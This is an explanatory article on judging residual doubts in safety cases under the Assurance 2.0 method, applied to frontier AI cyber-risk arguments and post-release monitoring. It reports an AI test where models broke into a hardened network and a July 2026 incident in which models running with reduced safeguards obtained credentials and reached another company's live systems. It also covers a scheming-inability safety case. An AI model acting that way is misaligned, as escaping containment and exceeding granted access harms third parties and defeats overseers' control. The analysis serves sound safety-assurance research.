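# Assessing residual risk in a safety case when the ways harm could occur are not known in advance

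## What is a residual doubt in a safety case?

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risks of using a system for a stated purpose are acceptably low. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear power stations, aircraft and military equipment, and since about 2024 some developers of artificial intelligence have begun to as well. A residual doubt is an objection to the argument that its writers could not or chose not to remove, and that they ask a decision-maker to accept. Accepting it requires someone to estimate how likely the doubt is to prove true and how bad the result would be. That estimate is hard to make when the doubt concerns a harm that nobody can describe in advance.

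Safety cases began in energy, petrochemicals and transport, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). Assurance in those industries used to mean following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Under a safety case, a system is presumed unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe. The developer must explain why the completed tests are enough, not just list them. Usually the developer writes the case, a third party reviews it, and a board or a regulator uses it to make a decision.

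### One claim and one doubt

Every safety case consists of claims, evidence, and argument steps that connect them. In an example from *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), engineers want to use random tests to show that a system is reliable, as some nuclear engineers do. The tests are worth little without a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, called a test oracle. So one claim in the case is that the oracle is sound. The evidence is a record of extensive checks of the oracle against the previous version of the system. The argument step is a written justification for inferring the claim from that record.

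A critic now attaches a defeater, which is a recorded doubt or objection aimed at a claim, a reasoning step or a piece of evidence. The critic points out that the checks used the previous version, so they may show nothing about how the oracle judges this one. The objection is to the reasoning step from the record to the claim, not to the record itself.

How much damage it does depends on whether the evidence can tell a sound oracle from an unsound one. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a comparison of two probabilities: P(e | c), the chance of seeing evidence e if claim c is true, and P(e | ¬c), the chance of seeing the same evidence if the claim is false. One popular measure of the weight of evidence, which Kemeny and Oppenheim devised, is

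(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)).

Take some invented figures. If a sound oracle would pass the old checks nine times in ten and an unsound one only once in ten, the weight is 0.8. But suppose the requirements have changed since then, and the oracle goes wrong only on the new ones. An unsound oracle would then pass the old checks nine times in ten as well, and the weight falls to zero. (In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby would settle for "low", "medium" and "high" in place of numbers.)

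Investigating the defeater can end in three ways. In the first, the developers compare the requirements of the two versions and find no difference that matters to the oracle. This refutes the defeater, and the claim stands. Keeping the exchange on file is useful because the next reviewer will probably ask the same question. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting such doubts, includes fields for the reason behind a dismissal and its assumptions, so that reviewers can reopen the matter if circumstances change.

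If the comparison turns up new requirements, the critic was right. In the method's terms, the developers have sustained the defeater, and they must now change something. They might check the oracle against the new requirements or rewrite the argument, and if the investigation exposes a fault in the system, they must fix it. Until they make the necessary change, the claim counts as unsupported but not as false, because an oracle that nobody has checked against the new requirements may still be a good one.

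The remaining outcome is to accept the doubt. Suppose the developers repeat the checks but rely on people to trace every requirement that changed, and people sometimes miss things. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, list human tracing of requirements among the ordinary sources of doubt that diligence cannot fully remove. The developers cannot refute the objection that one requirement slipped through, and they may have no practical way to rule it out. If they judge the flaw insignificant, they can mark it as a residual doubt and leave it in the case as a valid objection that they have considered and accepted.

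Counting the doubts, or defeaters, that developers have resolved cannot replace that decision. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes an older measure, from Goodenough and colleagues, that compares the number of resolved defeaters with the total. A case with nine of its ten defeaters resolved scores the same whether the tenth concerns a trivial omission or a flaw that could kill people.

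### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed their method, Assurance 2.0, from long experience with systems that must not fail. Bloomfield worked for Britain's nationalised electricity company on ways to assess the software that would protect the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, and then co-founded Adelard, a safety consultancy. Rushby, at the research institute SRI International in California, helped to develop tools for proving mathematically that software meets its specification. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they recount this history and argue that many steps in older safety cases were merely suggestive, meaning that the evidence made the claim likely without establishing it. In Assurance 2.0, they want each step's supporting claims, taken together, to logically entail the claim above them, because they think any gap in the reasoning may hide a flaw in the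 system.

Assessors then examine the case from four perspectives. They check its logical soundness, meaning that the reasoning holds together and each premise has strong enough support. They may estimate the probability that the top claim is true, mostly to compare parts of the argument and decide where more work should go. They actively search for defeaters, since people who build a case for a system tend to notice what favours it. And they assess the residual risk of the remaining doubts, sorting these by seriousness so that they can eliminate "all but negligible risks", as Bloomfield and Rushby put it in their summary, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024).

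A safety case must give the decision to deploy a system indefeasible justification, which means that the support is so strong, and objections have been treated so thoroughly, that no credible remaining doubt would change the decision. Developers can stop once the case meets this standard. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) stresses that the standard falls short of certainty, because some uncertainty always remains and reducing it costs money. A case can therefore be indefeasible and still contain residual doubts, provided that assessors have examined them and made a conscious decision about each.

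Bloomfield and Rushby hold that a case loses its indefeasibility when there may be doubts that nobody knows about. Read literally, this would mean that almost no safety case is indefeasible, since there may always be such doubts. The word "credible" in the definition therefore has to limit the condition. Presumably there must be a specific reason to suspect that something has been overlooked, not just a bare possibility. Where the line falls between the two is a matter of judgement.

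In most safety cases, developers take the known hazards one at a time and argue that they have dealt with each. This proves the system safe only if the list of hazards is complete, so they must separately claim that it is. They normally support that claim with evidence that a competent team carefully carried out an accepted form of hazard analysis. This is evidence of how good the search was, and only indirectly of what it missed. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that, since nobody can know the list is complete, such an argument amounts to saying that the developers know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

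### Why AI developers and governments became interested

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Their developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing severe risks, typically by naming dangerous capabilities and the precautions each would require. A framework covers every system a company builds, but it does not explain why one particular system, released in one particular way, is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases to fill that gap. They also favor safety cases because outsiders can criticize an explicit argument, and because developers can choose whatever methods suit a fast-changing technology while regulators focus on the result.

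AI developers also have less guidance than other engineers. Car makers and writers of aircraft software have standards that set how much rigour a given level of risk requires. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found no such standard for frontier AI, so its developers have to work out for themselves how much assurance is enough. The researchers tried Assurance 2.0 on an AI system to help with this.

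Critics of safety cases in older industries have complained that they create a false sense of assurance. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. Assurance 2.0 also requires knowledge that AI developers mostly lack, because Bloomfield and Rushby hold that justified confidence depends on a near-complete understanding of how a system works and what its hazards are. They warn in their 2022 report that AI systems may lack the designed structure that could provide reasons to believe they are safe.

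*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers, working part-time for three months, used Assurance 2.0 to examine a published safety argument by Google DeepMind. DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. One premise was that severe harm would require stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The reviewers found counterexamples in ordinary accidents. In 2012, for example, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million, although nobody had hidden anything. The example shows that the premise left out a route to severe harm that had already occurred elsewhere, though it does not show that Gemini would cause such a loss.

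### Risk, and three degrees of ignorance

Bloomfield and Rushby define risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. Their standard example is a system that can tolerate two faults. Experience suggests that this is enough for any expected mission, but a third fault could always occur. In this example, assessors can calculate the risk by consulting records of how often faults occur and working out what a third would do. If a third fault would occur in one mission in 100,000 and cost $20 million (invented figures again), the expected loss is $200 a mission. The developers can then compare this with their threshold of concern, the level of risk above which the method does not allow a doubt to stay in the case as residual.

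Calculating the sum requires knowing the harm mechanism, which is the chain of events by which the system causes or contributes to a loss. That chain may be partly or wholly unknown.

Sometimes people know how a harm could occur but not how likely it is. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a secure system whose cryptographic key might become too short because of advances elsewhere. Engineers can describe every step, from the better code-breaking technique to the exposed data, and can say who would be harmed, but they have no record from which to calculate how soon such an advance will come.

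In other cases people can name the kind of loss but not the mechanism. Anyone can list a long failure of a country's payment systems as a possible loss today, but the attack that causes it may use a technique nobody has invented yet. The claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks", from the case that Barrett and colleagues studied, concerns this kind of harm. Assessors can say something about severity because they know what could be lost, but they have no chain of events to examine step by step when they assess likelihood.

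Sometimes the kind of loss is missing from everybody's list. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 largely because these gases were neither poisonous nor flammable, which were the dangers people knew to look for in a refrigerant. Nobody knew to look for damage to the ozone layer, and the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified this risk only in 1974. An assessor in 1930 would have had no likelihood or severity for ozone damage to enter in the sum, and no reason to think that an entry was missing.

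These degrees of novelty have no sharp boundaries, because almost any accident is new if described in enough detail, and almost none is if described only as "something fails and people are hurt." For the purposes of a safety case, a harm is novel if nobody has described its mechanism by the time of the assessment. The undiscovered attack on a payment system is novel in this sense, as ozone loss was in 1930. Even for harms like these, Assurance 2.0 requires anyone who proposes to leave a doubt unresolved to show that its risk is acceptably low.

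## How does Assurance 2.0 assess the risk of a residual doubt?

This requirement follows from how assessors judge whether an argument is sound. In Assurance 2.0, an open defeater disables the claim it targets, so assessors must treat that claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case, as unsupported. A single trivial doubt would therefore make a whole safety case fail, and since some doubts always remain, no case could pass. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid this by having assessors judge the argument as if any defeater that developers have marked as residual were absent.

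*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* acknowledges that ignoring some doubts looks odd, because the argument is supposed to give confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, and the ignored doubts might reveal such faults. The paper justifies ignoring them on the grounds that they pose an insignificant risk. Until somebody has shown this, a verdict of "sound" is worth little, because the assessors may have reached it by ignoring an objection that would have changed their minds.

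Bloomfield and Rushby later specified that developers must show that the risk from each residual doubt is below the threshold of concern. This risk combines the chance that the developers were wrong to treat the doubt as residual with the worst consequences it could have. If a flaw would usually cause a brief shutdown but could cause a fire, the developers must use the fire as the consequence when they assess the risk.

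### Three ways for the argument to fail

Bloomfield and Rushby also use the residual doubts to derive an upper limit on the probability that the top claim is false. To do this, they sort the doubts into three kinds, according to how the argument could fail. For example, the top claim might be that a delivery drone will make its next 1,000 flights without a crash caused by its flight controller (the drone and all its figures are invented).

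A deductiveness doubt is a suspicion that the argument leaves out a case, so that the subclaims may all be true and still not entail the claim above them. For example, the drone's controller can tolerate two sensor faults, and the argument covers flights with zero, one or two faults but not three. The developers could add an assumption that three faults will never occur together, but Bloomfield and Rushby prefer an open defeater marked as residual because a reader of the case will notice it more easily.

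An evidential doubt concerns the link between a piece of evidence and the claim it supports. The drone's developers used a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it and raises an alarm wherever it cannot prove that a certain kind of error is absent. Many of these alarms are false. Engineers review them to dismiss the false ones, but occasionally dismiss a real one too. Bloomfield and Rushby think it can be worth recording this weakness as a residual doubt of its own. If assessors instead slightly lowered their confidence in every claim that depends on such a review, the reductions would be scattered across the case and nobody would see their total effect.

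An interior doubt is about a reasoning step that has the right form but may not apply to the system. The drone's computers vote on each sensor reading, and the developers cite an accepted theory that voting hides the effect of a faulty sensor. Suppose the theory holds only if a faulty sensor sends the same wrong reading to every computer, and the developers have justified that assumption only weakly. Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer a stronger justification, but in some circumstances they would accept the doubt as residual. They do not allow this when somebody suspects that the step is wrong, because the consequences could be serious and adding a missing subclaim can only repair a step that is incomplete. Developers must investigate such a doubt and eliminate it.

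Now write C for the top claim. Let D be the event that some step has a gap, E the event that some piece of evidence fails to establish its claim, and I the event that some reasoning step does not hold for this system. If none of these has happened, the evidence establishes the lowest claims, each step carries the truth upward, and C is true. So C can be false only if at least one of the three has happened:

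P(¬C) ≤ P(D or E or I) ≤ P(D) + P(E) + P(I)

The second inequality holds because adding the three probabilities counts any overlap more than once. The sum is therefore never too low, whether or not the doubts are independent.

An argument can also fail because its parts do not fit together, for instance when one step relies on a slightly different claim from the one established below it. Bloomfield and Rushby leave this out of the sum because their software, Clarissa/ASCE, can check for it mechanically. They reach the same limit in more steps, by repeatedly splitting the probability that C is false and replacing the awkward factors with 1, which can only raise the result. They have since stopped recommending sums of doubts as a general measure of confidence, explaining in December 2025 that the sums are very pessimistic and hardly reflect how the argument is built. The sums are therefore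 poor estimates of the probability that C is false, but they can still serve as upper limits on it.

For the drone, suppose that a third fault occurs on one flight in 100,000. The chance of meeting one in 1,000 flights is then about 0.01. Suppose the developers put the chance that a wrongly dismissed alarm will cause a crash at 0.004, and the chance that the voting theory does not apply at 0.001. The limit is

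0.01 + 0.004 + 0.001 = 0.015

If the three doubts were independent, the chance that at least one was true would be 0.0149, so adding their probabilities gives nearly the same result. If they overlapped as much as possible, the chance would be 0.01. The probability of a crash could be lower, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. The drone may well fly safely even though the voting theory does not apply to it.

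### The missing term

The derivation works only "if we have correctly identified all residual doubts", a condition that Bloomfield and Rushby state in passing. They need it to replace the probability that the argument has a gap with the total probability of the recorded gaps, and to do the same for faulty evidence and faulty reasoning steps. Without it, the argument might fail in a way nobody has recorded, and the sum would omit the probability of that failure.

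Let U be the event that the argument fails in some way that no recorded doubt describes, and let D, E and I now cover only the recorded doubts. The limit becomes

P(¬C) ≤ P(D) + P(E) + P(I) + P(U)

If P(U) is 0.0001, the drone's total rises negligibly, from 0.015 to 0.0151. If P(U) is 0.1, the total is 0.115, and the other three estimates contribute little to it. Even if the developers halved every recorded doubt, the total would fall only to 0.1075.

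The figures in the case can't show which of these situations the developers are in. A long list of small, well-studied doubts might mean that they searched thoroughly and found nearly everything, or that they searched thoroughly but only in familiar places. If they leave P(U) out, 0.015 limits only the part of the probability that comes from doubts they have thought of, and treating it as the limit on the chance of a crash amounts to assuming that P(U) is zero.

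### Third faults and dismissed alarms

The sum also doesn't account for severity. A crash makes the claim about the drone false whether it happens in an empty field or in a crowd. To find the risk of a doubt, Bloomfield and Rushby would ideally have assessors assume the doubt is true, then trace which faults it could lead to and which failures those faults could cause. The assessors would then estimate how often the failures would happen and how severe they would be, taking the worst case at every step. Bloomfield and Rushby say this is feasible for some doubts but less so for others.

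Assessors can trace the doubt about a third fault. Say the drone has five sensors, and each fails on one flight in 1,000, independently of the rest. Any particular three will fail together on one flight in a billion. There are ten ways to choose three sensors out of five, so at least three will fail on about one flight in 100 million. The engineers can also work out what the controller will do with only two working sensors, and so how much harm the failure would cause.

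Even here, the estimate depends on engineers having thought of the right causes. If ice disables all five sensors at once on one flight in 100,000, the estimate that assumes the sensors fail independently is too low by a factor of a thousand. But engineers can look for ice and check flight records to see how often this has happened.

The doubt about dismissed alarms is harder to assess, though developers can estimate its likelihood from statistics on how often people get such reviews wrong. Suppose that the drone's engineers dismissed 500 alarms, and that tests show one in fifty of their dismissals is wrong. The code then contains about ten real bugs. If each bug is triggered once in 100,000 hours of flight, some bug will be triggered about once in 10,000 hours. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider the worst case, in which every dismissal was a mistake. The drone would then have 500 bugs,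 and one would be triggered about every 200 hours. Each bug would still be triggered very rarely, but together they would cause trouble far too often. In such a case, Bloomfield and Rushby want the developers to reduce the doubt, for example by using a better theorem prover, which would settle more of the alarms automatically, or by checking the code with a different kind of analysis.

The severity is the difficult part to assess, because nobody knows what a missed bug would do. It might garble a log entry or stop the motors, and an engineer who knew which would not have dismissed the alarm. Bloomfield and Rushby call the potential consequences "very hard to ascertain" and suggest that statistics on the reviewers may be the best that assessors can get.

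The assessors can still fill the gap by assuming the worst result, say a crash costing $500,000. If the drone flies 500 hours a year, a bug that strikes once in 100,000 hours would strike once in 200 years, for an average loss of $2,500 a year. Each dismissed alarm has a one in fifty chance of hiding such a bug, so it carries an expected loss of $50 a year. This figure is probably too high, since most bugs would not crash the drone. The engineers can use it because they know the worst harm a bug in this controller could cause, even without knowing the effect of any particular bug.

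### Significant, minor and negligible

Bloomfield and Rushby sort assessed doubts into three levels. A doubt is significant if its risk is above the threshold of concern, so developers have to eliminate or mitigate it, which may mean changing the system.

A minor doubt is below the threshold on its own, but many like it could exceed the threshold together. The Assurance 2.0 example is the fallible review of alarms, where "10 might be acceptable, but not 100". The example has no figures for the risk, but those for the drone show how this can happen. If the threshold is an expected loss of $1,000 a year, ten dismissed alarms would pass at $500, while a hundred would fail at $5,000. The limit is nineteen, because the twentieth alarm would bring the total up to the threshold. The 500 alarms that the drone's engineers dismissed would carry an expected loss of $25,000 a year, so the developers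 would have to resolve most of them by some better method.

Negligible doubts are so slight that even a large number of them together stay below the threshold. For example, some static analysers produce warnings about style, such as a confusing variable name. A thousand warnings, each with an expected loss of one cent a year, would come to $10 a year. Bloomfield and Rushby add that whether style warnings are negligible depends on local policy.

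If developers can keep the number and combined severity of a category of minor doubts below the threshold, the category counts as manageable, and its doubts may stay in the finished case. As worded, the rule applies to each category separately. Five categories with an expected loss of $900 a year each would all be manageable, but the case as a whole would have an expected loss of $4,500 a year. To judge whether the system is safe enough, assessors also have to add up the expected losses across categories.

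Bloomfield and Rushby are inconsistent about whether manageable doubts may remain. In their October 2024 summary, they tell developers to eliminate every risk that is not negligible. Taken literally, this would fail a case with ten dismissed alarms, which would pass under the longer report. They do not appear to have tightened the rule, because the August 2025 revision of *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* lists "manageable" as a fourth level and accepts such doubts at the final assessment. Their December 2025 report keeps the same four levels and rule, although its introduction again mentions only negligible risk.

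The difference seems to come from loose wording. The December report allows manageable doubts but then describes everything that passes the classification as "truly negligible". "Negligible" is apparently both the name of the lowest level and a general word for any risk small enough to accept. The summary is only two pages long and is intended as a memory aid that does not replace the full documents, so the longer rule is the one to follow.

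### How exact the estimates must be

Developers can sort doubts into levels without calculating the exact risk. Bloomfield and Rushby require them only to show that the risk is well below the threshold, so that the gap between the two allows for error in the estimate. If the threshold is $1,000 and the estimate is $50, the true risk could be nearly twenty times the estimate and the doubt would still pass. An estimate of $800 would leave much less room for error, because a true risk just 25% higher would reach the threshold.

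Bloomfield and Rushby rely on what they call "best-efforts expert review" to estimate the risks. The experts assess the risks, decide where the threshold lies, and document both. Bloomfield and Rushby present this as the best option at present, and hope that historical experience and cautious probability models may help later. They do not require the experts to set the threshold before estimating the risks. Requiring this would be a sensible precaution, since experts who do both at once can move the threshold to let an awkward doubt pass.

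The procedure had changed little by December 2025, when Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that they usually assess the threshold qualitatively. Assessors who want a number can instead state how confident they are that a doubt will have no impact. This number is a personal judgement, but they must justify it in writing by explaining how likely harm is, how severe it could be at most, and how many times the doubt arises.

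### Doubts that nobody has identified

All of this applies only to doubts that somebody has written down. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's definition, an indefeasible case may contain known doubts that people have consciously accepted, but not unknown doubts. The first three terms of the four-term sum therefore need not be zero. People cannot accept P(U) in the same way, because nobody can examine the doubts it covers. If any case is to meet the condition, however, the condition cannot require P(U) to be zero, only small enough that it would not change the decision.

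Bloomfield and Rushby try to keep P(U) small by searching for doubts systematically. Every step in an Assurance 2.0 argument belongs to one of a few standard types, so they propose listing the typical objections to each type and checking every step against the relevant list, perhaps automatically. They also suggest drawing on collections of flaws from past systems. They take particular care over assumptions that everyone involved makes without noticing, which the philosopher Slavoj Žižek calls "unknown knowns". These are fairly easy to deal with once somebody points them out, because the developers can often add the assumption and evidence for it to the case without changing the rest of the argument.

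To explain how an assessor would know that the search had gone far enough, Bloomfield and Rushby compare it with hazard analysis. Engineers judge a hazard analysis by the track record of the technique, the reasons for trusting it and the diligence of the people who applied it, rather than by the number of hazards it finds. This is a reasonable way to tell a good search from a poor one, but it does not give a value for P(U), because two equally diligent searches may leave very different amounts undiscovered if one system is familiar and the other is new.

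Because of the same limit, Bloomfield and Rushby concede that an argument by hazards shows only that the developers know of no unsafe circumstances. They make this concession while considering whether safety cases should follow intuitionistic logic, a stricter logic in which refuting "the system is not safe" does not prove "the system is safe", because a proof has to establish the claim directly. Most safety cases contain arguments that divide a claim by hazards, and these would fit badly with such a rule. Bloomfield and Rushby decide that the rule would be too onerous and settle for ordinary logic, with an informal preference for direct arguments.

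In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby do allow for unknown doubts in the case. They write that a residual doubt may represent a missing or unknown subcase, or a concern that nobody can link to a particular part of the argument. The drone's developers could therefore attach a defeater worded "something may be missing here" and mark it as residual. This would move P(U) into the first term of the sum, among the deductiveness doubts, where readers can at least see it.

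A doubt that something may be missing would still need a value. Bloomfield and Rushby had noted earlier that a strict assessor would give zero confidence to any claim with such a gap, and so to the top claim as well. Because this makes the calculation useless, their software lets users leave the confidence unchanged or choose a value in between. With dismissed alarms, assessors could count the alarms, test the engineers and assume a crash as the worst result, but they have nothing to count and no error rate to measure when the doubt is only that something may be missing.

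## Why is the assessment hard when the harm is novel?

Barrett and colleagues ran into this difficulty in 2025, when they applied Assurance 2.0 to an outline of a safety case about cyberattacks. The outline came from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the claims a developer would make and the evidence each would need, and leaves developers to fill in the results for their own system. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute.

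The template is for an inability argument, which holds that a system can't cause a harm even with all its safeguards removed. Goemans and colleagues chose this type of argument because it is the simplest and best understood, and because AI developers mostly relied on it at the time. They chose cyberattacks because researchers already had a fairly good idea of how AI might contribute to them.

### Two kinds of attack

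To argue that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, Goemans and colleagues divide attacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, developers describe who might use the system, how, and against what target. For example, someone with technical skills but no expertise in security might use it to find weaknesses in software that runs critical national infrastructure. They then test the system on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a computer to find a hidden string of characters. The system passes if it can't raise such a person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Developers start with the easiest attacks, because a system that can't help with these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.

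Novel attacks resemble nothing known, so developers may be unable to foresee or test for them. Goemans and colleagues propose watching for them after release. The developer must show that it monitors the system and the wider world adequately, will revise the safety case if a new risk appears, and can take the system offline quickly in an emergency.

This half of the template leaves open the possibility that the system could enable a novel attack and relies on the developer to notice and react, so it is not really an inability argument. Yet it is meant to support the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks at all. Even perfect monitoring could not establish that, because there is nothing to detect until an attack has begun. At most, monitoring could show that no attack would last long enough to do unacceptable harm.

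Barrett and colleagues added deadlines to this half, stressing that the details were hypothetical. In their version, monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, the developers revise the safety case within five more days, and they take the system offline within one day of finding that the case's main claim has become false. If each step follows the last without delay, the process takes at most seven days.

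They then attached a defeater to the evidence for one-day detection, noting that people have launched novel attacks without AI that stayed undetected for many weeks. They cite the Stuxnet worm and the Pegasus spyware as examples. If detection took six weeks, the system would remain online for 48 days instead of seven.

Barrett and colleagues thought this defeater would probably survive investigation. To see how Assurance 2.0 would handle it, they assumed that the monitors would eventually find every attack and that the only remaining doubt, a minor one, was how quickly. They found that assessing the risk still posed what they call a "conundrum".

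### The argument, premise by premise

Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Developers can't test a system for harms that nobody can describe.
2. They therefore offer monitoring after release instead.
3. Monitoring may miss something new, or notice it too late.
4. Assurance 2.0 requires developers to assess the risk of that doubt before they accept it.
5. The assessment needs a likelihood and a severity, and nobody can estimate these convincingly for a harm that nobody can describe.

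Barrett and colleagues suspect that the same problem will arise with other harms from frontier AI and other types of safety argument. They also write that Assurance 2.0 appears to have no method for the assessment. This is a little too strong as a general criticism, because Bloomfield and Rushby recommend expert review and explain what the experts should trace. But it is fair for novel attacks, where there is no chain of faults and failures to trace.

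Examiners cannot test for a particular attack that nobody has described, but they can test a system's ability to invent attacks by giving it a goal and no known way to reach it. AISI did this with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it secured without planting any route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the results, which AISI published in December. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research part of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools.

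The models also benefited from a router that AISI had misconfigured. AISI had intended them to break into the outer machines before they could reach protected services, but the error let them skip that step. The result is therefore weaker evidence about well-defended networks than it first appears. It also shows that even a network's designers, who know it best, can miss a route through it.

Assessors can learn from such a test that a system is able to find new routes, and revise their estimate of how likely a novel attack is, but they can't learn which route a real attacker will take or what the damage will be. Once examiners have recorded a route, it is no longer novel, and the remaining uncertainty is about the routes they haven't seen. Barrett and colleagues assume that some testing of this kind is possible. They suggest resolving their defeater by modifying the system so that it is less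 able to cause novel attacks, then collecting new evidence, which developers could not do if they had no way to test for that ability.

Goemans and colleagues call monitoring "one solution", and developers could also restrict who may use the system, add safeguards or decline to release it. Monitoring would not be enough for some systems. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't take those copies offline. In 2025, models with published weights were six to ten months behind the leading models in AISI's internal cyber evaluations. AISI found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the gap had since narrowed, but cautioned that this did not predict whether such models would match the most recent advances.

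The premise that monitoring may miss something new is harder to dispute, though a new technique can still have familiar effects. A bank can notice that money is missing before it knows how the thieves got in. But attackers try to hide these effects too, and the claim in the example is that monitoring detects *all* novel attacks within a day, so a single late discovery would make it false. In Barrett and colleagues' worked example, the monitors are only slow, but in their conclusions they ask whether the monitors could detect the attack at all. If nobody detects an attack, the developer never starts to revise the case or shut the system down.

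Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment before developers accept the doubt, but they don't have to accept it. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the doubt was minor so that they could continue the exercise. In a real case, only the assessment could establish this. If nobody can carry it out, the defeater stays open and the case fails, so the argument does not justify releasing the system. A decision-maker may find that result too strict, particularly if it would rule out almost every new system, but it is not a contradiction.

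Finally, novelty hides some parts of the risk more than others. Suppose the system enables n novel attacks a year, a fraction m of them escape detection on the first day, these continue for d more days on average, and each extra day costs h. The expected yearly loss from slow detection is then

n × m × d × h

Suppose, with invented values, that there is one attack in ten years (n), half of attacks are missed (m), and each missed attack lasts 40 extra days (d) and does $10 million of harm a day (h). The expected loss is then $20 million a year. Records of past attacks give assessors some basis for estimating m and d, although they omit any attack that nobody ever discovered. They are much less useful for estimating n and h if the system can do things that earlier attackers could not. If an assessor raised both n and h tenfold, the expected loss would be $2 billion a year, and the safety case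 would contain little evidence to show which figure was closer to the truth.

### Is it a regress?

Developers could keep adding monitors, each to catch what the earlier ones miss. If each monitor reliably caught half of the attacks that got past the earlier ones, three monitors would miss only one attack in eight. But a new technique might evade all three for the same reason, and then the second and third would add no protection against it.

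The problem Barrett and colleagues describe is close to circular. Developers turn to monitoring because they can't establish how dangerous novel attacks would be, but they need to know that to decide whether flaws in the monitoring matter. Barrett and colleagues notice something similar when they compare this task with the rest of the method. Assurance 2.0 mostly assesses confidence in an argument from outside, but here assessors have to judge directly whether deploying the system poses an unacceptable cyber risk, which is the question the safety case was supposed to answer.

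An upper limit on the risk would avoid this circularity, even if nobody could estimate the risk itself, because Bloomfield and Rushby require only that the risk be well below the threshold of concern. If the chance of a novel attack in a given year is at most p, and the total loss in that year is at most L, the expected loss is at most p × L. With a threshold of $1 million a year and an L of $50 million, developers need to show that p is well below 0.02. If they can't establish an upper limit on p, they have to set it to 1, and the doubt is acceptable only if L is well below $1 million. If they can't establish an upper limit on L, even a very small p doesn't show that the expected loss is below the threshold.

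A limit on how much harm could occur can depend on facts that hold whatever technique an attacker uses, such as how much money an account contains. People may doubt the limit too, but they can investigate ordinary doubts, such as whether a spending cap works, without imagining new attacks. The chain of doubts can therefore end. The assessment remains hard when nobody can justify a low enough limit.

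### Recorded doubts and missing ones

Slow detection is a doubt that somebody has identified. It applies to a specific part of the argument, there is evidence for it, and the developers can try to detect attacks faster. It belongs under evidential doubts in the four-term sum from the last section. Assessors may even be fairly sure that detection is slow, but they don't know what the consequences would be.

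Assessors don't know which claim to examine or what evidence to look for when nobody has identified the doubt. P(U) covers such doubts. It is the chance that the argument fails in a way that no recorded doubt describes. Barrett and colleagues mention that someone could object that their example considers only monetary harm. Until someone raised this objection, the assessment would have omitted deaths caused by an attack on a hospital. Once someone records it, the developers can add a claim about deaths and look for evidence.

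The template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, which turns many unidentified doubts into one identified doubt. Since "novel" means "not conventional", Goemans and colleagues can say that the two groups cover every possible cyberattack. But the developers know no more about the novel attacks than they did before they named the group, so the list is complete by definition rather than because a search succeeded. A full safety case also needs a separate claim, outside the template's scope, to establish that it covers every major type of harm, including those unrelated to cyberattacks.

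An event in July 2026 fell partly outside the template. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI was running several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards in a test environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. The template concerns decisions to deploy a system, and its monitoring begins after deployment, so it would not have covered harm during a test. People had thought of the general danger, since Goemans and colleagues had suggested future research on AI systems that act autonomously. But none of the template's defeaters described it, so anyone who added up only those defeaters would have left it out.

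### Contextual doubt

Barrett and colleagues conjecture that advanced AI may need a fourth kind of residual doubt beyond the three in Assurance 2.0. They call it contextual doubt, and it covers uncertainties outside the developer's control that significantly affect safety. They compare it to doubt about an operational design domain, the conditions in which engineers intend a system to work safely. A self-driving car's domain might exclude snow. They describe their analysis as preliminary.

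The original three kinds can already cover such doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby's "system" includes the context in which it operates. They describe the possibility of a third fault as uncertainty in the environment, and they treat it as a deductiveness doubt. Suppose that, after an AI system's release, attackers begin to combine it with a new hacking tool. If the argument lists the tools attackers might use but omits this one, there is a deductiveness doubt. If the developers' tests no longer represent real attacks, there is an evidential doubt. If the argument relies on a theory of attackers' behaviour that no longer applies because of the new tool, there is an interior doubt.

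Adding contextual doubt to the sum as a fourth kind would count some doubts twice, because it classifies doubts by their source and the three original kinds classify them by where the argument would fail. The sum would also still omit P(U). The category may be more useful as a prompt when searching for doubts, since a reviewer who checks an argument step by step might not consider what could change in the outside world next year. Barrett and colleagues suggest managing contextual doubts by monitoring the safety case while the system is in use, but this works only if the developers notice the change that matters.

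### The inability argument since 2024

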